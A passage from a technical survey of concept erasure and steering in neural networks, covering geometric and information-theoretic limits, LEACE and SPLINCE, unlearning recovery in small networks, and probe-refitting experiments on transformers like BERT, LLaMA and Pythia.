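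These results require a probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of other features, but the representation vectors need not be nearly perpendicular to each other. In the truth example, truth has representation vector (1, 0) and the unrelated feature has (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) still read both features perfectly.

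Garg and colleagues construct more extreme cases, where all representation vectors point in almost the same direction and all probe vectors do too. The cosine between any two representation vectors can be about 0.9, for example, while the cosine between a feature's own representation and probe vectors is only about 0.1. This requires vectors about 3.2 units long. If all lengths are close to 1 and the readings are nearly exact, each feature's representation and probe vectors must nearly coincide, and vectors of different features must be nearly perpendicular.

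This suggests an edit that reads with one vector and writes with the other. Scale feature i's probe so that bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, and use

h′ = h − (bᵢ·h)aᵢ

The edit sends aᵢ to zero and changes the reading of any other feature j by (bᵢ·h)(bⱼ·aᵢ). The first factor is at most about 1 and the second is less than ε, so each of these readings moves by at most about ε. An approximate linear edit can therefore do little harm to readable features even when their representation vectors overlap heavily. But in the extreme construction the edit has a norm of about 10, so it can greatly amplify noise that does not fit the sum of features. The overlap bound still applies, and the edit works well only because the permitted activations mostly avoid the directions it amplifies.

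The counting bounds do not show whether two particular concepts, such as gender and profession, overlap in a given model. They also do not give a usable maximum for a real residual stream, because they omit constant factors and we do not know how many features are active at once.

### Could another inner product remove the overlap?

The overlap bound depends on angles and lengths, but Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a reason to doubt that the usual angles are meaningful. In its last step, a language model gives the word y a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), where λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the word's output vector. If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix and every final activation by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, the dot products and probabilities stay the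 same, but the angles between output vectors can change. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it cannot determine which angles are correct.

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product, the rule that defines angles and lengths, according to meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are separable, because English and French each have a word for king and a word for queen. Under a causal inner product, separable concepts are perpendicular. The version they use is

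⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. This amounts to whitening the output vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Its derivation assumes that one concept's value in a randomly chosen word is uncorrelated with a separable concept's value. Even then many inner products qualify, and the researchers say they have no principle for choosing among them.

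If the target and control directions are perpendicular under the new inner product, their overlap is zero and the bound on amplification falls to 1. The same edits are possible as before, because the requirements Pu = u and Pv = 0 do not depend on the inner product. An oblique projection only counts as orthogonal because lengths are measured differently. Whether the amplification does harm depends on which lengths affect the rest of the network, and a transformer's normalisation step uses the ordinary length of the residual stream.

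Changing the inner product also cannot make parallel directions perpendicular or fit more than d mutually perpendicular directions into d dimensions, so these cases remain impossible.

There is also evidence that we can learn little about a model from perpendicularity under this inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues examine it in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, mainly as a later paper applied it to hierarchies such as animal and mammal. They ran that paper's code on emotion words and found that words for joy lay near zero on the sadness axis, where one might expect negative values. They saw the same pattern with invented categories that grouped words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus", and with random, untrained output vectors.

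High-dimensional geometry mostly explains this. Whitening brings the vocabulary's vectors closer to perpendicular, and makes them exactly perpendicular if there are at least as many dimensions as words. With fewer dimensions, random directions are still nearly perpendicular. Their typical cosine in d dimensions is 1/√d, or about 0.02 when d is 2,048.

The result for joy and sadness is not decisive, since a text can express both and the definition might count them as separable. The results for nonsense categories and untrained vectors are harder to dismiss. Given these results, finding two concepts perpendicular after whitening is weak evidence that editing one will leave the other unchanged, although they do not rule out a causal inner product.

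### When concepts depend on each other

Perpendicular directions do not help when the concepts are statistically dependent in the data. Information theory puts a number on this dependence limit. The mutual information I(Z;A) measures, in bits, how much seeing Z reduces uncertainty about A. The conditional entropy H(B|A) is the uncertainty about B that remains for someone who knows A. Let A be the target concept, B a control concept and Z the edited activation. If Z carries no information about A, then

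I(Z;B) ≤ I(Z;A,B) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;B|A) = I(Z;B|A) ≤ H(B|A)

The first step holds because Z carries at least as much information about A and B together as about B alone. The next step splits the joint information into two parts, and complete erasure makes the first part zero. The derivation doesn't depend on how the edit works, so it covers nonlinear and random edits as well as linear ones.

In the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, gender and profession are each balanced, and 90% of examples match the majority pattern. Profession contains 1 bit of information. Someone who knows the gender still has H(B|A) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the profession, so completely erasing gender leaves at most 0.47 bits of information about profession.

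In this case the true maximum is even lower, at 0.2 bits. The best possible edit replaces each biography with one of three labels:

- "Surgeon" for every female surgeon and a random ninth of the male surgeons.
- "Nurse" for every male nurse and a random ninth of the female nurses.
- "Withheld" for everyone else.

Each of the first two labels then goes to 10% of women and 10% of men, so the labels reveal nothing about gender. These two labels identify the profession of the 20% of people who receive them. The other 80% are half surgeons and half nurses, so their label gives no information about profession. A classifier given only the labels gets 60% of professions right. Revealing more people's professions would make some label more common for one gender, because every female surgeon and male nurse already has one of the first two labels.

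*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) applies similar reasoning to everything in the original activation X. The edit sees only X, so Z cannot depend on A except through X. This means I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A), and complete erasure implies

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|A)

For example, suppose X is one of 50,000 equally likely words, half male and half female. X contains 15.6 bits of information, and an edit that completely erases gender can preserve at most 14.6. An edit reaches this limit if it pairs each male word with a different female word and gives both the same representation, so that "king" and "queen" become identical. This loses only 1 bit out of 15.6, but a task that depends heavily on that bit can be damaged as much as profession was above.

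If some leakage is acceptable, the question becomes how little the edit can reveal about A while keeping at least u bits about X. The paper calls this minimum ε(u) the erasure funnel, and bounds it on both sides:

max{0, u − H(X|A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u·I(A;X)/H(X)

The lower bound follows from the same equation, since Z can hold at most H(X|A) bits that are not about A. In the word example, an edit that keeps 15.1 bits must leak at least half a bit about gender. To keep u bits, a crude edit can reveal the whole activation with probability u/H(X) and nothing otherwise, which achieves the upper bound. When keeping 14.6 bits, this edit leaks 0.94 bits about gender, whereas pairing the words leaks none. The lower bound may be unreachable on other datasets.

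The paper assumes that activations and concepts take finitely many values, that there are more possible activations than concept values, and that different concept values never produce the same activation (disjoint supports). The disjoint supports assumption means that an activation always determines the concept, so it fails when a biography gives no clue to gender. Finiteness is reasonable for a fixed set of word vectors, the intended case. For continuous activations, H(X|A) is typically infinite, which makes the general bound uninformative. The bound I(Z;B) ≤ H(B|A) avoids this problem because it requires only the concept labels to be discrete.

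### SPLINCE

Linear erasure asks for less than I(Z;A) = 0, and this leaves room to protect a dependent concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use that room. Their method, which they first called SPLICE and which is now known as SPLINCE, adds one requirement to LEACE. Let Σxz be the covariance of the activations with the concept to erase, and Σxy their covariance with the label of a task to protect. SPLINCE finds the map that changes the activations least, subject to

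PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy

The first condition gives linear guardedness. The second preserves the covariance between each activation coordinate and the task label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* notes that this is stricter than preserving only the overall size of the covariance, because an edit could keep the size while changing the direction.

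For a single concept and a single task, SPLINCE whitens the representations, applies the oblique projection from the overlap bound, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. The whitened concept vector serves as v and the whitened task vector as u. SPLINCE is identical to LEACE if these vectors are perpendicular and has no solution if they are parallel.

Suppose the activation is (a, b), where gender a and profession b are each +1 or −1 and agree 90% of the time. The covariance vectors are (1, 0.8) for gender and (0.8, 1) for profession. The two edits give:

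- LEACE: (b − 0.8a) × (0, 1)
- SPLINCE: (b − 0.8a) × (2.22, 2.78)

Both keep only the number b − 0.8a. It averages zero for each gender, so it linearly guards gender. But its sign always equals b, so profession survives completely, and gender can still be guessed from profession with 90% accuracy. SPLINCE does not beat the dependence limit, because information about gender remains in a form that linear guardedness permits.

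SPLINCE preserves the covariance with profession, while LEACE reduces it from (0.8, 1) to (0, 0.36). But SPLINCE changes the activations more, by a mean squared distance of 4.56 compared with 1.64 for LEACE.

The difference between LEACE and SPLINCE can disappear if we retrain the final linear layer. Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions, provided the new layer has no regularization and its loss has a unique minimum. An invertible linear map converts one set of edited activations into the other, and the new weights can compensate for this map. The result applies to LEACE and SPLINCE because they delete the same directions.

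The choice matters again if training penalizes large weights. In the example, the signal that SPLINCE leaves is 3.6 times as large, so the classifier can use it with smaller weights. The researchers tested this by training a classifier to distinguish professors from other people in biographies after erasing gender. As they strengthened the correlation between profession and gender in the training data, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE on a test set without that correlation. With a very weak penalty, the two methods performed indistinguishably, as the theorem predicts.

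The choice also matters if the final layer stays frozen, as is usual when editing a language model. Holstege and colleagues edited the last layer of three Llama models, trying to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. They measured the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" rose with a one-unit increase in a profession's stereotype score or factual score, where a factor of 1 means no effect.

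| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly removed the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE always kept a stronger factual effect than LEACE. But SPLINCE still changed the factual effect, whose factor rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3. Preserving covariance exactly in the activations therefore did not preserve behaviour exactly. The researchers have no theory of when protecting the covariance helps a frozen model, and they report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, where its larger changes can be disruptive.

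### Which limits a nonlinear edit can escape

The overlap bound applies only to linear maps. In the earlier example of two features that share one dimension, a linear map that deletes the negative feature, B, also deletes the positive one, A. When only one of them is active, a nonlinear map that sets negative numbers to zero deletes B and leaves A intact. The output layers that Samanta and colleagues train to suppress one of two opposite features rely on the same asymmetry between positive and negative values.

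A simple threshold is not enough in general, because Garg and colleagues show that their lower bound on dimensions also holds for probes that add a constant and an activation function to a linear reading. A more powerful nonlinear decoder can recover every feature value exactly from the activation if few enough features are active and the representation vectors suit compressed sensing. An edit could then subtract only zᵢaᵢ and leave all the other contributions unchanged, even when the control directions span the whole space. This requires noiseless activations and the complete list of representation vectors, and researchers have neither for a large language model.

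Some geometric limits apply to every edit, because different inputs can produce the same activation. In the shared dimension, A alone at strength 0.5 gives 0.5, and so does A at 0.8 together with B at 0.3 (0.8 − 0.3). An edit that deletes B should output 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, but its input is 0.5 both times, so no function of that input can give both outputs.

The dependence limit also applies to every edit, even one that can recover all the features. If an edit subtracted gender exactly from the nurse and surgeon biographies, profession would still indicate gender.

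## Small networks whose geometry is known

When erasure or steering fails in a language model, researchers usually can't tell whether the cause is estimation error or a geometric limit, because they don't know which directions the model uses to represent its features. In a small artificial network, they can set those directions themselves, so any failure must have a cause other than estimation error.

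### Deleting one of two opposed features

Samanta and colleagues tested the problem behind their overlap bound in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The input x lists the strengths of 16 features. Each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. The network computes

h = Ex and x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

The encoder E compresses the input into four numbers, h. The decoder weights U and biases b turn h into 16 outputs, and ReLU sets negative outputs to zero. Each column of E is the direction that represents one feature in h. The researchers chose a target feature, B, and a control feature, A, set the cosine between their directions, and held E fixed while they trained the decoder. They trained 100 networks at each of 15 cosines from 0 to −1, and another 30 at each of 0, −0.5 and −1 for closer comparisons.

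At a cosine of −1, A and B point in opposite directions along one axis, so no linear edit can delete B and keep A. The researchers tried three methods on the same 30 networks of this kind: ablating B's direction, applying LEACE, and output suppression, which leaves h alone and retrains the decoder with a penalty on the square of B's output. They measured detection of B by AUROC, the probability that B's output is higher for a random input with B than for a random input without it, where 0.5 is chance.

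| Edit | AUROC for B | Mean squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Ablation of B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Output suppression | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Ablation and LEACE reduce detection of B to chance, but they more than double the error for A. Always outputting zero for A would give an expected error of about 0.041, so A's output is useless after either edit. A better direction would not help, because the ablated direction was already exact. LEACE deletes the difference between class means, which lies along the same axis because B occurs independently of the other features.

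Output suppression doesn't affect A, because each output has its own weights and bias. But h still contains B, and a linear probe trained on h detects it with an AUROC of 0.867. The design guarantees that B remains in h, since the encoder is fixed and retraining the decoder cannot change h. The researchers next tested whether B's own output can easily detect B again, which the design doesn't guarantee.

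### Restoring a suppressed output

Before ReLU, B's output is z = u·h + b, where u is B's row of U and b is its bias. Suppression pushed z below zero for most inputs, and ReLU turned all of these values into zero. Restoring only the bias saved before suppression raised the mean AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815 across the 100 opposed networks in the sweep. With a threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

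Changing the bias shifts z by the same amount for every input, so it cannot change how z ranks the inputs. It can only raise values of z that ReLU would otherwise set to zero. The suppressed weights must therefore still have ranked most inputs with B above most inputs without it. Recovery was incomplete partly because A and B cancel when they occur together. In the 30 paired networks, the error for B on inputs with both fell only from 0.414 to 0.378.

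Another patch, which replaced ReLU(z) with |z|, reduced the error on inputs containing B almost as much as restoring the bias did, but it raised the output even more when B was absent. On inputs containing B, the mean squared error fell from 0.397 to 0.229, compared with 0.223 for the restored bias. To see the problem, suppose z = x_B − x_A − 1. An input with only B, at strength 0.5, gives z = −0.5 and an output of 0.5. An empty input gives an output of 1, and an input with only A, at strength 0.5, gives 1.5. In all 100 networks, every test input with only A produced a larger output than every input with only B. On ordinary mixed inputs the AUROC was 0.159, far below chance. Detecting this false recovery requires tests on inputs without B.

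Restoring the bias worked about equally well at all 15 cosines, with a mean AUROC between 0.810 and 0.817. The overlap between A and B determines how much a linear edit must damage A, but it has little effect on whether a suppressed output can recover.

Suppressing B also doesn't necessarily hide it. If B's true strength is t and the output is y, the loss (y − t)²/16 + y² is smallest at y = t/17. Dividing the original output by 17 would therefore lower the penalty and keep the AUROC at 0.853. Similarly, in networks with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the typical output for B shrank from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851.

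In networks with an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538. Restoring the output weights as well raised it to 0.688, still below the original 0.787, because the extra layer had also changed.

### Training the encoder as well

When the researchers also trained the encoder during suppression, at the same learning rate as the decoder, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023 in the opposed networks. A refitted linear probe then detected B with an AUROC of only 0.511, and restoring the bias gave 0.501.

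To find out why, they took networks they had suppressed with a fixed encoder, unfroze the encoder, and continued training in three ways. They then tested for B with a linear probe and with gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear classifier that combines many threshold rules.

| Further training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe AUROC | Tree probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
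| Other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs shrank B's direction even though B's own output had no part in the loss. B carries no information about the other features, so it only adds noise to their outputs. Samanta and colleagues prove that if B contributes a vector v to h, the extra error, under simplifying assumptions, is

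(σ²/n) vᵀHv

Here σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of outputs, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training can lower this error by shrinking v. Ordinarily the need for v in computing B's own output counteracts this pressure, but suppression removes that need. If B helped predict another feature, as gender helps predict profession, training might preserve part of v.

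The trees could still detect B after the linear probe had fallen to chance. Part of their success may come from the roughly one-fifth of inputs (0.9¹⁵) that contain none of the other 15 features, where any nonzero h, however small, must come from B. After suppression, adding noise equal to 10% of the hidden vector's typical pre-suppression size lowered the trees' AUROC from 0.718 to 0.506. With the same noise but no suppression, they scored 0.915. B's signal was therefore still present after suppression, but small enough for modest noise to hide.

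### How often opposed directions arise

Samanta and colleagues also trained 1,200 networks without imposing any directions, and counted how often the directions for A and B ended up nearly opposite (cosine below −0.9). This happened in 5.4% of runs when A and B occurred independently, and in 48.3% when they never occurred together. Features that never occur together can share an axis without cancelling each other. But the team prevented co-occurrence by deleting A or B whenever both appeared, which also made the two features rarer and may have contributed to the increase.

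*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports opposed pairs of features in another small trained network, including two pairs with cosines of −0.9998 and −0.9999. A sparse autoencoder, which learns a list of directions and describes each activation using a few of them, found the axis of each pair almost perfectly. But it represented the pair with a single direction that became active for one feature and never for the other, so ablating that direction does nothing to the second feature. Matching the shared axis more closely would not change this.

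### Unlearning in networks with readable weights

Output suppression is a simple form of unlearning, which means changing a trained network so that it loses one ability and keeps the rest. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied three other forms in networks whose weights can be read directly. They used a framework that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit introduced in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025).

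Each network has two layers and learns to decide whether a logical formula is true. A formula might have four clauses, each of which is true when four particular variables are all true, and the whole formula is true if any clause is. After training, some first-layer neurons have large positive weights on the variables of a particular clause. Others suppress false alarms caused by stray variables. Kodama and colleagues treat each clause as a concept, and they can see from the weights whether the network still encodes it. They compared three methods:

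- Gradient ascent reverses training on examples of the target clause.
- The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network to detect the target better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.
- Distillation trains a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the old one on data without the target.

The researchers tuned each method so that the network stopped detecting the target but still detected the other clauses. They then fine-tuned the edited networks for up to 60 rounds and counted a network as recovered if it detected at least 80% of target examples.

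| Method | Cosine distance from original weights | Recovered by training on the target | Recovered by training only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 100% | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 100% | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 100% | 0% |

A distance of 0 means the weights point in the same direction as before, and 1 means they are perpendicular to their original direction. Gradient ascent and task vectors thus stopped the networks from detecting the clause while barely changing its encoding. Fine-tuning with no examples of the target often restored detection. Recovery was more common when clauses shared variables, occurring in 83% of those networks after gradient ascent and in all of them after the task-vector method.

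Kodama and colleagues also compared the weight changes during erasure and recovery. For the task-vector method, between 91% and 100% of the recovery change, measured by length, lay along the line of the erasure change. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning restores the original encoding instead of drifting at random. But the variables in a clause are interchangeable, so any training that raises or lowers their weights together will move those weights along nearly the same line. The fractions were also nearly as high for control clauses, which the researchers had not tried to erase.

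Distillation was the most robust because the new network had never learned the target. Even when the fine-tuning data included the target and all the other clauses, no distilled network recovered within 60 rounds. This robustness requires training a new network on data without the target.

### Giving a concept its own dimension

Training can also arrange a network's features so that later edits do less damage. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained autoencoders to reproduce colours from their red, green and blue values. They scaled each hidden vector z to length 1 and chose the first coordinate axis in advance as the direction v for red. One extra term in the training loss spread the hidden vectors apart. Another, 1 − z·v, pulled examples labelled "red" towards v. About 83 labels among 96,064 training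 examples were enough.

Fixing the direction in advance meant it did not have to be estimated, but the edit could still damage other colours. Setting all weights into and out of the first dimension to zero raised the reconstruction error by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for its opposite, cyan, which lay at the negative end of the red axis. An edit that acted only on vectors with a positive red component raised the error for red by 0.28 and left cyan unharmed. That edit is nonlinear, like the ReLU that separates two opposed features.

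In a second design, Fraser and Wielopolski added terms that pushed all examples away from the first dimension and from the direction opposite red. The pull on labelled red examples eventually outweighed this push, so red occupied the dimension almost alone. Setting that dimension's weights to zero now raised the error for red by 0.34 and had no measurable effect on cyan. The red direction was the same in both designs. The result improved because training made the network store cyan elsewhere, which removed the geometric limit.

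This approach has several drawbacks. The second design used five hidden dimensions instead of four, and other features cannot share a dimension reserved for one concept. Researchers must choose and label the concept before training, so anchoring cannot fix a model that is already trained or cover a concept that nobody thought of beforehand. The loss terms also needed hand-tuned schedules, because Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked well.

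Results also varied between training runs. The researchers measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted the damage to it (R², where 1 is a perfect fit). Across 60 runs, the one-sided edit in the first design averaged 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while zeroing the weights in the second averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The error figures above come from a highly selective run of each design. In a transformer, reserving a dimension at one layer may not be enough, because the residual stream could carry the concept past that layer in other dimensions.

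### From small networks to large transformers

A single network in which an exact direction fails proves that geometric limits can occur. Small networks also let researchers test a mechanism by changing one part at a time, as Samanta and colleagues did when they removed B from the inputs. But we cannot infer from them how often concepts overlap strongly in a large transformer.

One reason is that small networks are unusually crowded. Shi and colleagues give a formula, the Welch bound, for how large the largest overlap must be when m features share d dimensions:

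max |ρ| ≥ √((m − d)/(d(m − 1)))

With 16 features in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.45 or more. With a million features in 6,500 dimensions, that minimum falls to 0.012, although training may still produce larger overlaps.

The features in these experiments are also mostly independent, unlike those in real text. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders on 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations, like the months of the year. The same kind of data produced different geometries depending on the number of hidden dimensions. With fewer than six, the feature directions formed a circle. With six to ten they formed opposed pairs, and with twelve they became perpendicular.

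The researchers then trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Related words formed clusters, particularly in networks with few hidden dimensions or a penalty on large weights. Some of the overlap was useful. For example, the word "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", which often appears in the same passages. Deleting the direction for "December" would also remove some evidence for "Christmas". In networks trained on real text, overlap between directions may therefore partly reflect statistical dependence between the concepts.

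Samanta and colleagues also tried their bias patch in a two-layer transformer with a 32-token vocabulary. The patch raised the average probability of the suppressed token from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Because increasing a token's bias always increases its probability, this result doesn't show that the transformer could still predict the token in appropriate contexts. Measuring how strongly concepts overlap in a large transformer would require estimating their directions first, which introduces the estimation error that small networks avoid.

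## Erasing concepts inside running transformers

Researchers can test an erasure in a running transformer by training a new probe on the edited activations, which tests whether a linear readout still recovers the concept. They can also let the forward pass continue and measure the output, which tests whether the model still uses the concept. The two tests can disagree because later layers are nonlinear and may recover a concept that no linear probe can detect, or because a probe may detect a concept that the model does not use.

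### Amnesic probing and concept scrubbing

In 2021, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which uses erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept. The method erases the concept at one layer, continues the forward pass, and measures how much the model's word predictions worsen. As a control, it erases random directions instead. If erasing the concept worsens predictions much more than the control does, the model presumably relied on the concept.

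The original experiments used INLP. *LEACE* replicates them on BERT with both INLP and its own method, also called LEACE, to erase a word's part of speech, which has 18 categories such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, yet a probe still predicted part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. Removing 17 is always enough for 18 categories, because the category means' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by category frequency, sum to zero, so at most 17 of them are independent.

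The two erasers also had their largest effects at different layers. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP removes nearly half of the space, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing the part of speech. The LEACE result is more credible, but a small effect at an early layer doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the part of speech there. LEACE equalizes only the class means, so the edited vector may still identify the word, and later layers could recover its part of speech from that.

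Concept scrubbing makes this harder by applying LEACE at every layer. Each edit changes what the later layers receive, so edits fitted to the unedited model might not erase the concept completely. The researchers therefore fitted the edits in order, passing the edited activations through each layer before fitting the next edit. They measured the model's loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

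| Model | No edit | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL is an earlier eraser that gives the same guarantee as LEACE but does not adjust for correlations between features. In LLaMA 7B it raised the loss by 2.55 bits, compared with 1.04 for LEACE. The researchers attribute the larger increase to SAL damaging other information. If they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

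LEACE probably also does some damage unrelated to removing part-of-speech information. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is. After LEACE, Pythia 12B had a higher loss than this predictor. Losing part-of-speech information cannot explain that, since the simple predictor has no information from the context at all. A likely reason is that the later layers received activations unlike any in training. The random control does not rule this out, because it matches the number of deleted directions but not how much the activations vary along them.

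### Refitting the probe

Many researchers use a simpler test. They ablate a single probe's direction and measure the model's accuracy, reading a large drop as evidence that the model uses the concept and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. In both cases, they assume that the ablation removed the concept. Jiang (2026) checked this assumption in *Refit the Probe* by training a new probe after each ablation.

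The experiments used three tasks in which the model has to keep track of a state as it reads a sequence:

- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- Permutations: which of six orderings of three objects results from the moves so far.
- Dyck: how deeply nested the brackets are at this point, from 0 to 10.

Jiang trained small four-layer networks of several kinds on these tasks, including transformers and Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M.

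Across 60 runs on the small networks, 58 of the probes refitted after the ablation came within 0.02 of their original accuracy. In the first layer of the small transformer, accuracy on Dyck was 1.000 before and after the ablation. In the last layer of the small Mamba network, accuracy on Parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. A probe with more than two classes has several weight vectors, and deleting all the directions they span did not prevent refitted probes from recovering their accuracy either.

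Ablating the probe's direction reduced the models' own accuracy by close to a third on Dyck but by at most 4.9% on Parity and Permutations, although the transformer's accuracy on Parity fell by 32% in a separate control experiment in the same paper. Ablating random directions with about the same variance as the probe's direction reduced accuracy by at most 0.4%, so the damage on Dyck did not come simply from deleting a high-variance direction.

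### Two copies in one vector

Jiang explains these results with an activation that stores a binary concept y twice, h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a refitted probe can read y from the second coordinate. If later layers use the first coordinate, accuracy collapses, as it does on Dyck. If they use the second, accuracy stays the same, as it mostly does on Parity. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs y, because the second coordinate still stores y.

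This is redundancy, but a better direction can fix it. Ablating (1, 1) removes both copies at once. A probe can miss this direction when one copy is noisier than the other. For example, let y be +1 or −1 and let the two coordinates be y + e₁ and y + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviations 0.25 and 0.5. The best probe relies more on the cleaner copy, with weights proportional to (4, 1). Ablating that direction leaves the perpendicular reading

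−(y + e₁) + 4(y + e₂) = 3y − e₁ + 4e₂

from which a refitted probe still gets y right 93% of the time. The difference of class means lies along (1, 1) instead. Ablating it leaves only e₂ − e₁, which contains no information about y.

If a refitted probe can still predict the concept, the ablation has failed, but erasing the concept may require removing only one direction. LEACE would need to remove only one for a binary concept like parity, and at most ten for the 11 nesting depths of Dyck.

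### What iterative erasure cost the models

To remove the concept more thoroughly, Jiang used INLP to delete up to 100 directions in the small networks and up to 256 in the pretrained ones. The table shows the transformers' averages over four training runs. The loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappeared, and the control deleted the same number of random directions.

| Model and task | Directions deleted | Refitted probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss after INLP | Loss after random deletion |
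|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, Parity | 96 | 66% (50%) | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Small transformer, Permutations | 96 | 19% (17%) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Small transformer, Dyck | 100 | 31% (9%) | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 140 | 54% (50%) | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 256 | 42% (9%) | 0.92 | 0.42 |

On Parity, Pythia lost 0.71 of its above-chance accuracy and the pretrained Mamba lost 0.89, while both lost less than 0.03 after random deletions. Jiang concludes that representations that looked irrelevant under single-direction ablation carry most of the task. On Dyck, random deletion is also destructive, because it removes 100 directions from a 128-dimensional space or 256 from a 768-dimensional one. The contrast is clearer with only 32 directions deleted, when the small transformer lost 0.83 on Dyck after INLP and 0.04 after random deletion.

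Erasure was often incomplete. In the pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs brought a refitted probe down to chance before reaching the limit. Jiang therefore treats the losses as a lower bound on the harm from complete erasure. But they are not a lower bound on the harm from losing the concept alone, because INLP also deletes other information, as it did in BERT. Repeating the test with LEACE, which would delete one direction for Parity, would help separate the effect of losing the concept from the effect of losing other information.

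The location of the edit also limits what can be learned from the Parity result. The model's task is to output the parity, which in the small transformer first becomes readable after the last layer, when only a normalisation step and the output layer remain. With two possible answers, choosing the higher of two linear scores is a linear rule, so the output layer is much like a linear probe. If no linear rule can find the answer at that point, the model will almost inevitably fail. The Dyck result is more informative because the edit comes after the first layer, with three layers still to follow.

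In one of the small Mamba runs, a refitted probe scored 51.4% on Parity after INLP deleted 23 directions, yet the model solved the task as well as before. The model appears to use a concept that no linear probe can detect, even though this edit also came after the last layer, where the output layer should have nearly as much difficulty as the probe. The nonlinear normalisation step might explain this, or the refitted probe might have missed a usable linear rule. One run is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

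In Pythia-160M, the probe for Dyck depth was most accurate after the last layer, at 98.8%, but ablating its direction did the most damage four layers earlier. Ablation there lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. In BERT the order was reversed, with probes for part of speech most accurate in early layers and LEACE doing the most damage near the end.

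### Compact directions that INLP missed

An informal experiment on gender in a 48-layer version of GPT-2 produced the same puzzle as INLP on word vectors. Deleting one probe's direction between layers 23 and 24 lowered a refitted probe's accuracy only from 95% to 90% and barely changed the text the model wrote. Affecting the model's use of gender required deleting more than five such directions, which suggested that the concept was spread over many dimensions. R-LACE then found a single direction whose deletion lowered the refitted probe's accuracy to about 50% and sometimes made the model write "she" where "he" fitted better.

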